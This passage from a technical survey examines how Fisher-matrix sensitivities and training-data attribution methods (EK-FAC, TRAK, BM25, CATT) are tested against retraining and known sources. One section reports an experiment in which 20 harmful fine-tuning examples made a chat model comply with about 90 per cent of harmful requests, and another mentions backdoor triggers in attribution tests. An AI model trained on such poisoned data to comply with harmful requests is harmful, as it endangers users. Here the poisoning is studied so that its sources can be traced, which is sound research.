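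Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, show that hidden-state changes of similar length can affect a model's predictions very differently. They measured how hidden states changed when a sentence was paraphrased and when its meaning was altered, then paired changes of each kind whose lengths differed by at most 10 per cent. The change in meaning altered the predictions at least twice as much as the paraphrase in 24 per cent of pairs in Mistral and 6 per cent in Llama 3. These percentages understate how often changes of similar length have unequal effects, because they do not count pairs in which the paraphrase had the larger effect.

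### Using the output matrix without the Jacobian

Using H at an earlier layer without the Jacobian can give the wrong sensitivities, because the coordinates there may play different roles. The substitution is possible in a transformer because the hidden state keeps the same size from layer to layer, so H and G have the same dimensions. Suppose the final hidden state has two coordinates with sensitivities 100 and 1, and the layers in between swap the two coordinates. The true sensitivities at the earlier layer are then 1 and 100, so using H there would reverse the ranking.

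Wang and colleagues tested this substitution in activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to a hidden state. They steered models towards different verb forms, for example from "run" to "runs", and measured how much the probabilities of unrelated tokens changed. For the same intended change, H caused more unintended change than G at every tested layer of GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-8B. The median ratio of H's unintended change to G's ranged from 1.35 to 2.72 in GPT-2 Small and from 1.41 to 3.56 in Qwen3-8B. In Llama-3-8B the ratios were 0.98 to 1.33, but each layer had only 5 to 18 cases, too few to settle the question. In a broader comparison on that model, G did better at each layer, though few of the individual differences were significant.

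In both 8-billion-parameter models, using H at an early or middle layer hardly changed the steering direction, which had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the plain gradient of the concept. Omitting the Jacobian generally did more harm at later layers, even though fewer layers remain after them, and Wang and colleagues do not explain why. The experiment is only indirect evidence about attribution scores, because steering multiplies a gradient by the inverse of the matrix and attribution scores do not use the inverse.

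### Sensitivity, causal contribution and training influence

Sensitivity describes a hypothetical push of unit length. Causal contribution is the change in the output when someone actually removes or replaces a word or feature. If a feature adds the vector av to the hidden state, where a is its activation and v its direction, removing it should cause a divergence of about

½ a² vᵀGv

A feature with sensitivity 4 and activation 0.1 then contributes 0.02, a ninth of the 0.18 contributed by a feature with sensitivity 0.04 and activation 3. An inactive feature contributes nothing to the current output, even if the model would be very sensitive to it.

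Even the contribution formula extrapolates from the effect of a small change. Suppose two features signal the same danger and the network refuses a request if either is active. Removing either feature alone doesn't stop the refusal, but removing both does. Deleting a word from a prompt is a larger change still, because it also shifts the positions of later words.

The sensitivity has no sign either. The predicted divergence is the same for pushes along v and −v, so G alone cannot show whether a feature made a particular answer more or less likely. Determining that requires the gradient of the answer's log-probability.

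Neither quantity identifies training documents. A prompt word can determine the next prediction without showing which documents taught the model the association. Concept Influence can use sparse features as queries, but it still needs to search the training set.

### Fisher Scope keeps one eigendirection

For each prompt token t, let Jₜ be the Jacobian of the final hidden state with respect to that token's embedding. Pushing the embedding in a random direction changes the predictions, on average, in proportion to

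tr(Gₜ) = Σᵢ λᵢ ‖uᵢᵀJₜ‖²

where λᵢ and uᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of H. Computing every term takes as many backward passes as the hidden state has dimensions. Fisher Scope, one of the methods of Liu and colleagues, keeps only the largest eigenvalue's direction and scores each token by ‖u₁ᵀJₜ‖, which takes a single backward pass for the whole prompt. Unlike the shortcut in the steering experiment, it includes the Jacobian.

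The omitted terms are never negative, so the truncation never raises a token's total, but it lowers some totals more than others and can therefore change the ranking. Suppose λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0.5. If token A has squared projections of 1 and 0 on the two directions, its total is 1. If token B has squared projections of 0.8 and 4, its total is 2.8. Fisher Scope still ranks A first because it uses only the first direction, where A has 1 and B has 0.8.

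The three-token model shows which effects are most likely to disappear. If the final hidden state consists of the logits, the eigenvalues of H are 0.167, 0.0145 and 0. The largest accounts for 92 per cent of their sum, and its eigenvector is about (0.73, −0.69, −0.04), so moving along it mostly raises one of the first two logits and lowers the other. Keeping only this direction reduces the third logit's sensitivity from 0.0099 to 0.00024, a factor of 42.

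In real models, the first direction may hold a smaller share. Picozzi found that the eigenvalues of H are roughly inversely proportional to their rank from the 2nd to the 80th. If this held exactly from the 1st to the 80th and the rest were zero, the largest eigenvalue would account for 20 per cent of the total.

Fisher Scope nevertheless works well on ordinary predictions. Liu and colleagues tested their methods on six language models by removing prompt tokens, using one benchmark for predicting words in passages and another for translation. Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope, which tracks the model's confidence, significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Liu and colleagues also report that keeping a single direction reduces accuracy only slightly in practice. This may be because the same prompt words often matter in several eigendirections,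 which would preserve the ranking even if most of the total is missing. Neither benchmark tests outputs that the model rarely produces.

### Fisher-IRG keeps the likeliest tokens

Tanvir and Zhong use the Fisher matrix to find directions that affect predictions more when the meaning of a sentence changes than when only its wording does. Building the matrix requires a gradient for every possible next token, so they keep the q likeliest tokens. If m is the combined probability of those tokens, the estimate is

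F̂ = Σ [p(y)/m] g(y) g(y)ᵀ, summed over the q likeliest tokens y

where g(y) is the gradient of log p(y) with respect to the hidden state. They compute these gradients from the full distribution and use the truncated one only for the weights.

In the three-token example, keeping the top two tokens retains 99 per cent of the probability. Raising the third logit changes the log-probability of each retained token at a rate of −0.01. Because the renormalised weights add up to one, the estimated sensitivity to this logit is 0.01², or 0.0001, whereas the true value is 0.0099. Renormalising cannot correct this, because nearly all of the true value comes from the missing token. The estimate for the first logit is 8 per cent too low, and the one for the second is 1 per cent too high. The retained probability is therefore a reasonably good guide to the error for the likely tokens, but not at all for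 the rare one.

For an omitted token with probability p, the estimated sensitivity to its logit falls from p(1 − p) to p². The estimate is 99 times too small when p is 1 per cent and about 10,000 times too small when p is 0.01 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also truncate the distribution, to 1,000 tokens in their larger models, but they then subtract the mean output weights of the retained tokens. In the three-token example, this gives a sensitivity of exactly zero. They state that the eigenvalues of G barely change with the number of tokens retained. This check is useful for the steep directions, which mostly reflect likely tokens, but it could miss the effect of dropping a rare token.

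A thousand tokens may also cover less of the distribution than expected. In Picozzi's eigenvalue calculations, the 512 most likely tokens held only 90 per cent of the probability on average. No context reached 99 per cent with 512 tokens, and 94 per cent of contexts were still below that level with 1,024.

Fisher-IRG divides one truncated matrix by another, which creates a further problem. It looks for directions v that maximise

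vᵀF_c v / vᵀ(F_p + εI)v

where F_c is the average matrix over sentences with a changed meaning, F_p is the average over paraphrases and ε is a small constant. Suppose a token has probability 0.01 in both groups but just makes the list in the first and just misses it in the second. The true ratio for its logit is 1, but the truncated one is about 99 if ε is negligible. A direction could then appear to track meaning simply because a token crossed the cut-off.

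Tanvir and Zhong note that the error depends on the omitted gradients as well as the omitted probability, which they give as a reason to test how the results depend on q. They compare subspaces with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, but this varies the number of directions rather than q. Testing q would mean increasing the number of tokens until the sensitivities of interest stop changing.

Their intervention experiments provide some support for the directions they found. In seven language models, they replaced the part of a hidden state that lay in the 16 chosen directions. Taking that part from a paraphrase caused an average divergence of 0.003, while taking it from a sentence with a different meaning caused 3.79. Replacing everything outside those directions with values from the sentence with a different meaning caused only 2.04. They measured divergence on the models' actual outputs, so the truncated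 formula could not have produced this result by itself. The experiments do not show that the method would find a direction that mainly affects a rare token.

### Truncation, sampling and rare harmful outputs

Sampled estimates have high variance, while truncation gives the same wrong answer every time. The errors for the third logit in the example are as follows.

| Estimate | Average value | Standard deviation | Typical error |
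|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled token | 0.0099 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| 1,000 sampled tokens | 0.0099 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 |
| Top two tokens | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0098 |
| Top eigendirection | 0.00024 | 0 | 0.0097 |

Sampling needs about a hundred draws to have the smaller error, as in the earlier comparison with the empirical Fisher. But anyone who repeats the sampling will see from the disagreement between results that they are unreliable.

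Neither shortcut is necessary if the direction is already known. One can compute how the push changes every logit and take the variance of those changes over the full vocabulary. Picozzi describes a way to multiply G by a vector with one forward and one backward derivative calculation through the network, without dropping any tokens. Truncation saves work mainly when a method needs the whole matrix or its eigenvectors. In that case, adding a suspect token to the list makes the estimate considerably more accurate. In the example, keeping the first and third tokens gives a sensitivity of 0.0109 for the third logit, which is only 10 per cent too high.

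Even the exact Fisher matrix gives little weight to rare outputs, because it measures the change in the whole distribution. Suppose a harmful token's probability rises from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent while the other probabilities shrink in proportion. The KL divergence is 0.0095. Shifting two equally likely harmless words from 50–50 to 57–43 gives 0.0099. A safety investigator would care far more about the hundredfold increase, but KL divergence ranks the harmless shift slightly higher.

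When a harmful output can be specified in advance, the gradient of its log-probability is a better starting point. In the three-token example, the third token's log-probability rises at a rate of 0.99 as its logit increases, and the rate would be even closer to 1 for a rarer token. Semantic Scope, another method from Liu and colleagues, similarly scores prompt words by their effect on one chosen token's logit. Harmful answers can also begin with ordinary words, so the next-token distribution at the start of the answer may contain no sign of the harm. In that case, the query should cover the whole answer.

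### What sparse features leave out

The features of a sparse autoencoder reproduce a hidden state h only up to a remainder:

h = b + Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ + e

Here b is a constant vector, aᵢ is the activation of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, and e is the reconstruction error. The autoencoder in Picozzi's experiments keeps only the 32 largest activations for each token. Attribution to the features assigns nothing to e, even if e affects the output.

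A small reconstruction error can have a large effect. Suppose the features account for a component of length 1 in a direction with sensitivity 1, and the error has length 0.2 in a direction with sensitivity 100. The error makes up less than 4 per cent of the total squared length, but removing it would cause a divergence of about 2, compared with about 0.5 for removing the feature component. An autoencoder trained to minimise the squared length of the error can still leave errors like this, because squared length doesn't take sensitivity into account.

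Some reconstruction errors are large. In a separate experiment on the same model, Picozzi trained sparse autoencoders on activations with artificial features planted in them. The autoencoders explained 54 per cent of the variance with ordinary training and 62 per cent with a modified method. The autoencoder in the ablation experiment was trained differently, so its error may be smaller.

Replacing h with its reconstruction and measuring the KL divergence would show how much the reconstruction error matters for a given prompt. Removing features one at a time does not show this, because if the error is kept, its effect is never measured, and if it is dropped, the features are being removed from a slightly different model.

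Scores for single features also leave out the interactions between them. If removing feature i changes the hidden state by Δᵢ, the predicted divergence from removing features 1 and 2 together is

½Δ₁ᵀGΔ₁ + ½Δ₂ᵀGΔ₂ + Δ₁ᵀGΔ₂

If two features each cause a divergence of 0.1, together they cause 0.4 if they change the logits in the same way, and none if their effects cancel. A harmful behaviour that depends on many features could therefore be important even though each feature has a low score.

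### The test on 303 feature ablations

Picozzi compared the Fisher formula with actual ablations in Pythia-410M. Picozzi selected 71 features at layer 12 using 18 groups of contexts, then tested them on 18 other groups, where 57 of the features were active. Setting one active feature to zero at a time gave 303 feature-context combinations. For each, Picozzi computed the predicted divergence ½ΔᵀGΔ, where Δ is the change in the hidden state caused by the ablation, then measured the true divergence over the full vocabulary.

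The Fisher formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measurements. Activation magnitude alone reached 0.896, since features with larger activations also cause larger changes when removed. The difference was 0.101 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.069 to 0.136), so the Fisher formula's advantage is unlikely to be due to chance.

This is strong evidence that the formula can rank the total effects of removing features, even though setting a feature to zero is not an infinitesimal step. But it comes from one autoencoder on one layer of one small model, and the 303 ablations repeat features and contexts. The rank correlation also does not test the predicted magnitudes. In a steering experiment on 11 models, Picozzi compared two ways of achieving the same change and used the Fisher matrix to predict the ratio of the disturbances they would cause. The measured ratio averaged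 92 per cent of the prediction for the smallest interventions and 76 per cent for the largest. Selecting features on ordinary contexts can also miss one that becomes active only on an unusual harmful request.

Total divergence was also the quantity that the formula approximates, so Picozzi ran a further comparison on the same ablations with attribution patching. This method multiplies the gradient q of a chosen objective by the change in the hidden state, qᵀΔ, to predict how much the objective will change. The objective here was a signed combination of selected tokens. The Fisher-based alternative divides the squared prediction by the disturbance to the whole distribution:

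(qᵀΔ)² / ΔᵀGΔ

The rank correlations with three measured outcomes were as follows.

| Measured outcome | Fisher-based ratio | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute size of the signed effect on the objective | 0.525 | 0.987 |
| Share of the total probability change that fell on the selected tokens | 0.935 | 0.506 |
| Agreement with the expected signs of the changes | 0.746 | 0.354 |

The ratio can rank a selective feature above one with a larger effect on the objective. If one feature changes the objective by 2 with ΔᵀGΔ equal to 8, its ratio is 0.5. Another that changes the objective by only 0.1, with ΔᵀGΔ equal to 0.01, has a ratio of 1. Attribution patching ranks the first feature far above the second. Attribution patching is therefore better for finding the features that most changed the probability of a harmful answer, while the Fisher-based ratio is more useful for choosing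 a feature to remove with little effect on other outputs.

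## Tests against retraining and known training sources

An attribution can be correct in three senses. Its scores may predict how the model's output changes after retraining without certain documents. Its top-ranked documents may be the ones known to contain the relevant information. Or its ranking may match those of other attribution methods, which is often the only practical check when a model is too large to retrain.

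These senses come apart as soon as several documents state the same fact. Let θ measure how strongly a model favours the true answer, and suppose that training minimises

N · ½(1 − θ)² + ½θ²

where N is the number of documents that state the fact and the last term is weight decay. The minimum is at θ = N/(N + 1). With one document, θ is 0.5, and deleting the document lowers it to zero. With 50 documents, deleting one lowers θ by only 0.0004, but deleting all of them lowers it by 0.98. A method that predicts single deletions perfectly would give each of the 50 sources a score of 0.0004, and would rank them all below an unrelated document that shifts θ by 0.001. A keyword search would find all 50 sources without predicting any of these changes. And two methods that share a faulty approximation can produce the same ranking even if it fails both of the other tests.

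### How researchers score predictions against retraining

To build a leave-one-out reference, researchers delete one training example, retrain the model, and record how its result on the query changes. They repeat this for a few dozen examples, then compute the rank correlation between the recorded changes and the influence scores.

The linear data-modelling score (LDS) uses random subsets of the data instead. For a subset S, the predicted output is the sum of the scores of its members,

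g(S) = Σ τᵢ, summed over the examples i in S

where τᵢ is positive if example i raises the output. Researchers train a model on each subset, measure its actual output, and take the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs across the subsets. Suppose four examples have scores of 3, 1, 0 and −1, and that four subsets contain examples 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and 3 and 4. The predictions are 4, 3, 0 and −1. If the retrained models give 2.0, 1.7, 0.4 and 0.5, only the last two are in the wrong order, and the LDS is 0.8.

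Removing half of the data usually changes the output far more than removing one example, so seed noise affects an LDS less than it affects a leave-one-out correlation. But the LDS is insensitive to facts that many documents repeat. A random half of the data will usually contain between 18 and 32 of the 50 sources in the example above, so θ varies only between about 0.95 and 0.97. Neither measure tests the size of the scores, because both use only ranks.

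### EK-FAC against replayed training runs

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, present a software library for training-data attribution and test several methods against a leave-one-out reference. They used pretrained versions of GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) and OLMo-3 (7 billion). They trained all of each model's parameters further on 512 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each, for 16 steps with the AdamW optimiser.

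The researchers then replayed the run 50 times from the same starting point, each time leaving one randomly chosen passage out of its batch and keeping everything else the same. After each replay, they measured the change in loss on 64 new passages. This method is called trajectory-specific leave-one-out retraining because it measures a passage's effect within one particular run. For each of the 64 passages, they computed the rank correlation between the scores and the measured changes, then averaged the correlations.

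| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.85 | – | – |
| MAGIC | 0.83 | – | – |
| AdamW-influence, sampled coordinates | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| EK-FAC, projected | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| EK-FAC, full | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| TrackStar | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

A dash means the method needed more memory than a single processor had. AdamW-influence follows an example's effect through later optimiser steps, including AdamW's running averages. The row with sampled coordinates is an average over ten sets of 8,192 gradient entries per layer. Projected EK-FAC compresses each layer's activations and output gradients to 64 numbers each before fitting the curvature.

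Projection lowered the correlation on OLMo-3-7B from 0.40 to 0.30, but cut the time for all 64 queries from 57 minutes to about two. On the two smaller models it made little difference to the correlation. Those differences are too small to interpret, because every correlation was computed from the same 50 deletions from a single run. Two implementations of full EK-FAC differed by 0.02 on GPT-2.

EK-FAC does worse than AdamW-influence partly because it ignores the order of the training data. The learning rate in these runs rose briefly and then fell steadily, so a passage in one of the last batches moved the parameters less than an equally informative one near the start. The replays reflect this difference, but EK-FAC, which is evaluated only at the final parameters, does not. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the gap comes from errors in the curvature matrix and how much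 from ignoring order. It also covers only 16 steps of further training, a much smaller problem than attributing a behaviour to a whole pretraining corpus.

The score depends heavily on the choice of reference. In the GPT-2 experiment by Quirke and colleagues, EK-FAC had an LDS of only 0.257. Their training set-up also differed, so the gap between 0.26 and 0.66 has more than one possible cause, and neither figure is a general measure of EK-FAC's accuracy on GPT-2.

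### Poor results on fine-tuned chat models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the most negative assessment in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They tested LiSSA, plain gradient products, and DataInf, which replaces the inverse Hessian with a closed-form approximation. They compared these with RepSim, which uses no gradients and finds training examples whose hidden states resemble those of the query.

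In one task, Li and colleagues mixed 20 harmful examples into harmless instruction data. The fine-tuned Llama model complied with about 90 per cent of further harmful requests, compared with under 1 per cent after training on harmless data alone, so the harmful examples as a group were clearly responsible. When half of the data was harmful, the gradient methods ranked a harmful example first in 83 to 95 per cent of cases. When 8 per cent was harmful, they did so in 0.1 to 7 per cent of cases on Llama and 10 to 21 per cent on Mistral, compared with 8 per cent for picking an example at random. RepSim ranked a harmful example first in at least 96 per cent of cases, although on Mistral only 16 per cent of the harmful examples were in the top positions.

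Two further tasks gave similar results. For sentences from five emotion categories, the top-ranked example belonged to the right category in 27 to 44 per cent of cases. When the data contained five different backdoor triggers, the top-ranked example had the right trigger in 16 to 43 per cent of cases. The gradient methods did well only on arithmetic questions (94 to 99 per cent) and reasonably well when there was a single trigger (72 to 82 per cent).

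Li and colleagues offer three explanations: the inverse-Hessian product is inevitably inaccurate at this scale, fine-tuning may not have converged, and a change in parameters need not correspond to a change in behaviour. They consider the last the most fundamental and conclude that the field needs a different approach.

Their results make the first explanation hard to assess, because the experiments tested influence functions with hardly any curvature correction and did not include EK-FAC. On Mistral, LiSSA and the plain gradient product differed by at most 0.1 percentage points on every task, so LiSSA's inverse must have acted almost like a constant multiple of the identity matrix, as happens with strong damping or too few steps.

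The usual response to the second explanation is to estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which does not require a converged model. But this changes the target from the effect of retraining to the PBRF, so it does not accurately predict what retraining would do.

The third explanation is only partly right as a criticism of the formula. The score multiplies the parameter change by the query gradient, so a change that does not affect the query adds nothing to the score. But the formula cannot correct a badly chosen query. For instance, a harmless example written as a numbered list may have made the layout of a harmful answer more likely. Li and colleagues count such an example as an error because they define a correct attribution by category and do not test individual examples by retraining. Their results still count against trying to find a few harmful examples by scoring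 one full answer.

RepSim's success may also depend on the test, because it did very badly in a later benchmark where the sources did not look like the queries.

### CATT: invented facts with known sources

When a model is trained on ordinary text, nobody can be sure where it learned a fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA on the synthetic documents that make up their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT).

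One task trains a model on functions that always return the same value. Yu and colleagues added new tokens to the vocabulary for the functions and their values, so these tokens could not have appeared in the pretraining data. A language model wrote the source documents in seven genres, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. Queries have the form "The output of f(67) is", and no source document contains that phrase or uses the queried input.

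The other task teaches sorting rules. For example, a depot sends luggage with a red strap to the Birch queue and all other luggage to the Cedar queue. The source documents list several cases and state the rule. The queries use a different kind of luggage and a new combination of properties, so the model has to apply the rule.

Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per fact, N, from 1 to 50. They also made a version of the function task with distractors, one for each source document. A distractor is a single line that copies the query's format and ends in the correct value but is about a different function. They measured the share of a fact's N source documents that ranked in the top N. Random ranking would give 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors. For 50 facts, the averages over all values of N were as follows.

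| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| TRAK | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| RepSim | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Plain gradient product | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

BM25 is a standard keyword-search formula that gives more weight to rare words. It easily scores best because each function has a unique name and each rule has its own property words. TRAK compresses gradients by random projection and estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients. RepSim ranked every distractor above the source documents for the same fact, which suggests that it responds to how a text looks rather than to what the model learned from it.

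Redundancy lowered recall for the two best gradient methods. As N rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall on the function task fell from 0.88 to 0.07 and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. The number of facts mattered less for most methods, but at ten documents per fact, increasing the number of facts from 50 to 100 cut EK-FAC's recall from 0.67 to 0.22.

Some of the decline could come from fewer repetitions of each document rather than from redundancy. Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps at about 1,000, so the model saw each document 200 times when N was 1 but only four times when N was 50.

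A distractor could be a real influence, since it teaches the model to produce the right value in exactly the format of the query. With at least five documents per fact, accuracy was 100 per cent without distractors and 78 to 99 per cent with them, so they did not help as a group. But a particular distractor could still have raised the probability of its own value, and Yu and colleagues did not test this by retraining without individual distractors.

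### Why cross-entropy mutes confident tokens

Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to the loss used for the training gradients. Let p be the probability the model gives to the correct token, and let f = log[p/(1 − p)] be its log-odds. The cross-entropy loss is

−log p = log(1 + e⁻ᶠ)

and differentiating it gives

∇(−log p) = −(1 − p) ∇f

The cross-entropy gradient is therefore the gradient of the negative log-odds multiplied by 1 − p. If the model has learned a fact well and predicts the token that states it with p = 0.999, this factor is 0.001. For an unpredictable filler word with p = 0.1, it is 0.9. If the two log-odds gradients are equally long, the filler word's cross-entropy gradient is 900 times as long as the fact token's.

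The proposed remedy is to use −∇f for every training token. Under cross-entropy, one document about a sorting rule ranked 1,499th out of 1,500, and its ten highest-scoring positions were mostly names of items. With log-odds, it ranked 12th, and the highest scores moved to the words for the correct queue. On the function task, the answer token was 5 to 11 times as common among the top ten positions as in the documents as a whole when log-odds were used, compared with 0.2 to 1.3 times under cross-entropy.

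TRAK already computes log-odds gradients, but then multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens, to convert back to cross-entropy. In the version with distractors, this factor was 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors and below 0.01 for the memorised sources. The distractors therefore got about twenty times the weight of the memorised sources, which explains TRAK's recall of zero.

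Cross-entropy gives the right training gradient for estimating how the finished model would respond to slightly more weight on a document. If the model has memorised the document, that response is small. But retraining from scratch without the document also removes its effect early in training, when p was still low. The log-odds gradient may do better in retraining tests because it is not scaled down as p rises, even though it is not a more accurate estimate of the finished model's response.

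An accurate inverse curvature matrix can offset some of the muting. If a parameter affects only a token with probability p = 0.999, its Fisher value is p(1 − p), or 0.000999. Dividing the muted gradient of 0.001 by this value gives about 1, which cancels the muting. Adding damping of 0.01 to the Fisher value reduces the result to 0.09. This fits the finding that EK-FAC, which Yu and colleagues ran with practically no damping, handled cross-entropy best. However, they used an empirical Fisher, which is least reliable for a model that has memorised its training set, so EK-FAC's low scores in CATT may not apply to the standard version.

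The benefit of log-odds may also be smaller for pretraining data. The models in CATT were trained on each document at least four times, and fine-tuning lowered their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, by 16 to 30 percentage points. A model trained on most of its corpus only once is less likely to assign probabilities near 1 to the tokens that state a fact.

### Pooling the highest-scoring tokens

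Only a few words in a document state the fact, and the scores of the others are mostly noise. Suppose a document has 240 tokens. Five state the fact and score 10 each, and the rest scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 3. The five tokens raise the document's average by 0.21, but noise gives that average a standard deviation of 0.19, so many documents without the fact will score higher. The average of the ten highest scores is about 8.6 for this document and 6.4 for one without the fact, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so using this average widens the gap from one standard deviation to about four.

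Yu and colleagues therefore score each document by the average of its ten highest token scores. Combining this with log-odds raised the recall of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points, averaged over all three tasks. EK-FAC reached a recall of 1.00 on the function task, with and without distractors, and 0.55 on the sorting rules.

They call the problem dilution, but their detailed results for the version with distractors point to a simpler cause as well.

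| Method | Cross-entropy, average | Cross-entropy, sum | Cross-entropy, top ten | Log-odds, average | Log-odds, sum | Log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient product | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A distractor has about 12 tokens and a source document about 250. Averaging divides a document's total score by its length, so it favours the distractors by a factor of about 20. Adding the log-odds scores instead brings EK-FAC to 0.99 without selecting tokens, so most of the gain on distractors comes from removing this bias toward short texts.

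Top-ten pooling can be misleading for predicting the effect of retraining because it ignores negative scores. A document with ten tokens that strongly support the answer and ten that strongly oppose it gets a high score, although its total effect may be zero. Tuning the number of tokens to keep also requires known sources, and the best number was larger for the sorting rules than for the functions.

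### Removing the documents that state a fact

Yu and colleagues also tested their changes by retraining, using FTRACE-TREx, an older benchmark of real facts. They trained mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter language model, on 1.56 million examples made from sentences in Wikipedia abstracts. The benchmark labels which examples state each fact. For 50 facts the model had learned from this data, there were 11,522 such examples. For each method, Yu and colleagues removed 11,522 examples according to its ranking, retrained the model with up to eight seeds, and compared its accuracy on the 50 facts with that of models retrained on the full training set.

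| Examples removed | Share of the fact-stating examples among them | Fall in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All examples marked as stating the facts | 100% | 9 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| EK-FAC, cross-entropy | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 27% | 44 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds, top ten tokens | 28% | 46 |
| TRAK, original | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| Plain gradient product, cross-entropy | 8% | 7 |
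| Plain gradient product, log-odds | 17% | 22 |

The standard errors are 2 to 5 points, so the main differences are well beyond chance. Keyword search found three quarters of the known sources and ordinary EK-FAC found a sixth, yet removing the training data selected by keyword search lowered accuracy half as much as removing the data selected by EK-FAC. Even deleting every marked source lowered accuracy by only 9 points. The 2023 paper that introduced TRAK reported the same reversal between TRAK and BM25.

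One reason is that a model can answer a factual question without having read a sentence that states the answer. If it has learned that people with a certain kind of name usually come from Italy, it may guess a birthplace correctly. Some of the top-ranked examples teach such patterns. Removing the examples EK-FAC selected based on log-odds also lowered scores on other facts of the same type, such as other birthplaces, by 14 to 15 points, while scores on facts of different types changed by at most 4 points. Scores on the 50 chosen facts fell about three times as much as scores on related ones, so the rankings were fairly specific, but they were not lists of evidence for each fact.

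The marks may also miss some sentences that imply a fact. But this would explain why removing the marked sentences had so little effect only if the unmarked ones were enough to teach most of the facts.

Using log-odds as the loss made accuracy fall further for every method in this test, whereas keeping only the top ten tokens changed the size of the fall by at most 6 points. Tests against both retraining and known sources therefore support changing the loss, while the evidence for token pooling comes mainly from CATT.

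### Corpora filtered for grammar and facts

CATT uses fine-tuning on a small set of artificial documents. Sindlinger and colleagues ran a similar test on pretraining. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences that contained it. They then took the queries that only the full-corpus model answered correctly and checked whether the top-ranked sentences for that model contained the property.

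They trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text and studied four constructions:

- reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" and not "herself";
- quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" and not "There are all cars";
- questions such as "Which girls ran?" and not "Which ran girls?";
- words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation.

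With the largest corpus, filtering lowered accuracy on reflexives from 75 to 50 per cent, which is chance level. It had little effect on "there" sentences, where the filtered model still scored 91 per cent, perhaps because the filter missed some examples.

Each method ranked 5 million sentences. K-FAC was the best gradient method on all four constructions. The share of its top ten sentences that had the target construction was 86 per cent for "there" sentences, at most 51 per cent for the questions and for words like "anymore", and 30 per cent for reflexives. Gradient similarity without a curvature matrix was the weakest method throughout. BM25, a keyword baseline, found reflexives perfectly because the pronoun identifies them. It matched K-FAC on the questions and did worse on the other two constructions. Including a keyword baseline therefore shows how much of a task is word matching.

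Many of the sentences counted as misses were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it can teach the model that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. In the earlier retraining experiment by Dai and colleagues, models lost accuracy on a grammatical rule after retraining without influential sentences that were not direct examples of it. The 30 per cent precision for reflexives may therefore understate the share of useful sentences, although Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without the other 70 per cent to see how many mattered.

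Facts were harder to test than grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues used statements about two entities, such as a country and its capital, and trained another model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Removing the sentences that mentioned both entities, and often those that mentioned just one, lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points. Of 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, only 261 met the condition that the full model got them right and the filtered model got them wrong. For the rest, the experiment could not confirm that the supposed sources were the real ones.

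Even for the confirmed facts, at most 26 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities. The figure was 35 per cent for the model trained on the openly licensed text, and TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top ten mentioned only one of the two. In another analysis, 22 per cent had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to their rescaling of every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Averaging over tokens favoured short distractors in CATT for much the same reason.

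*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2025) obtained a similar result when it applied EK-FAC to larger models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues report that documents supporting a fact reached the top 500 in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. Given the retraining results on FTRACE-TREx, EK-FAC was not necessarily wrong in the other cases, because other documents may have mattered more. But failing to find a source for a claim in the top 500 documents gives little reason to think that the corpus contains none.

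The eigenvalue correction that distinguishes EK-FAC from K-FAC made almost no difference to the grammar results. On a smaller sample of 500,000 sentences per construction, average precision was 56.1 per cent with the correction and 55.9 per cent without it. With the damping reduced tenfold, the corresponding figures were 55.4 and 55.0 per cent. In the small image networks of Hong and colleagues, dropping the correction noticeably lowered the LDS. The two results are compatible, since the correction can improve predictions of the effect of removing half the data without changing which ten sentences rank highest. Sindlinger and colleagues also compressed the gradients, which could have hidden a small benefit, and they trained only one model for each corpus size.

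### Agreement between methods and shared confounds

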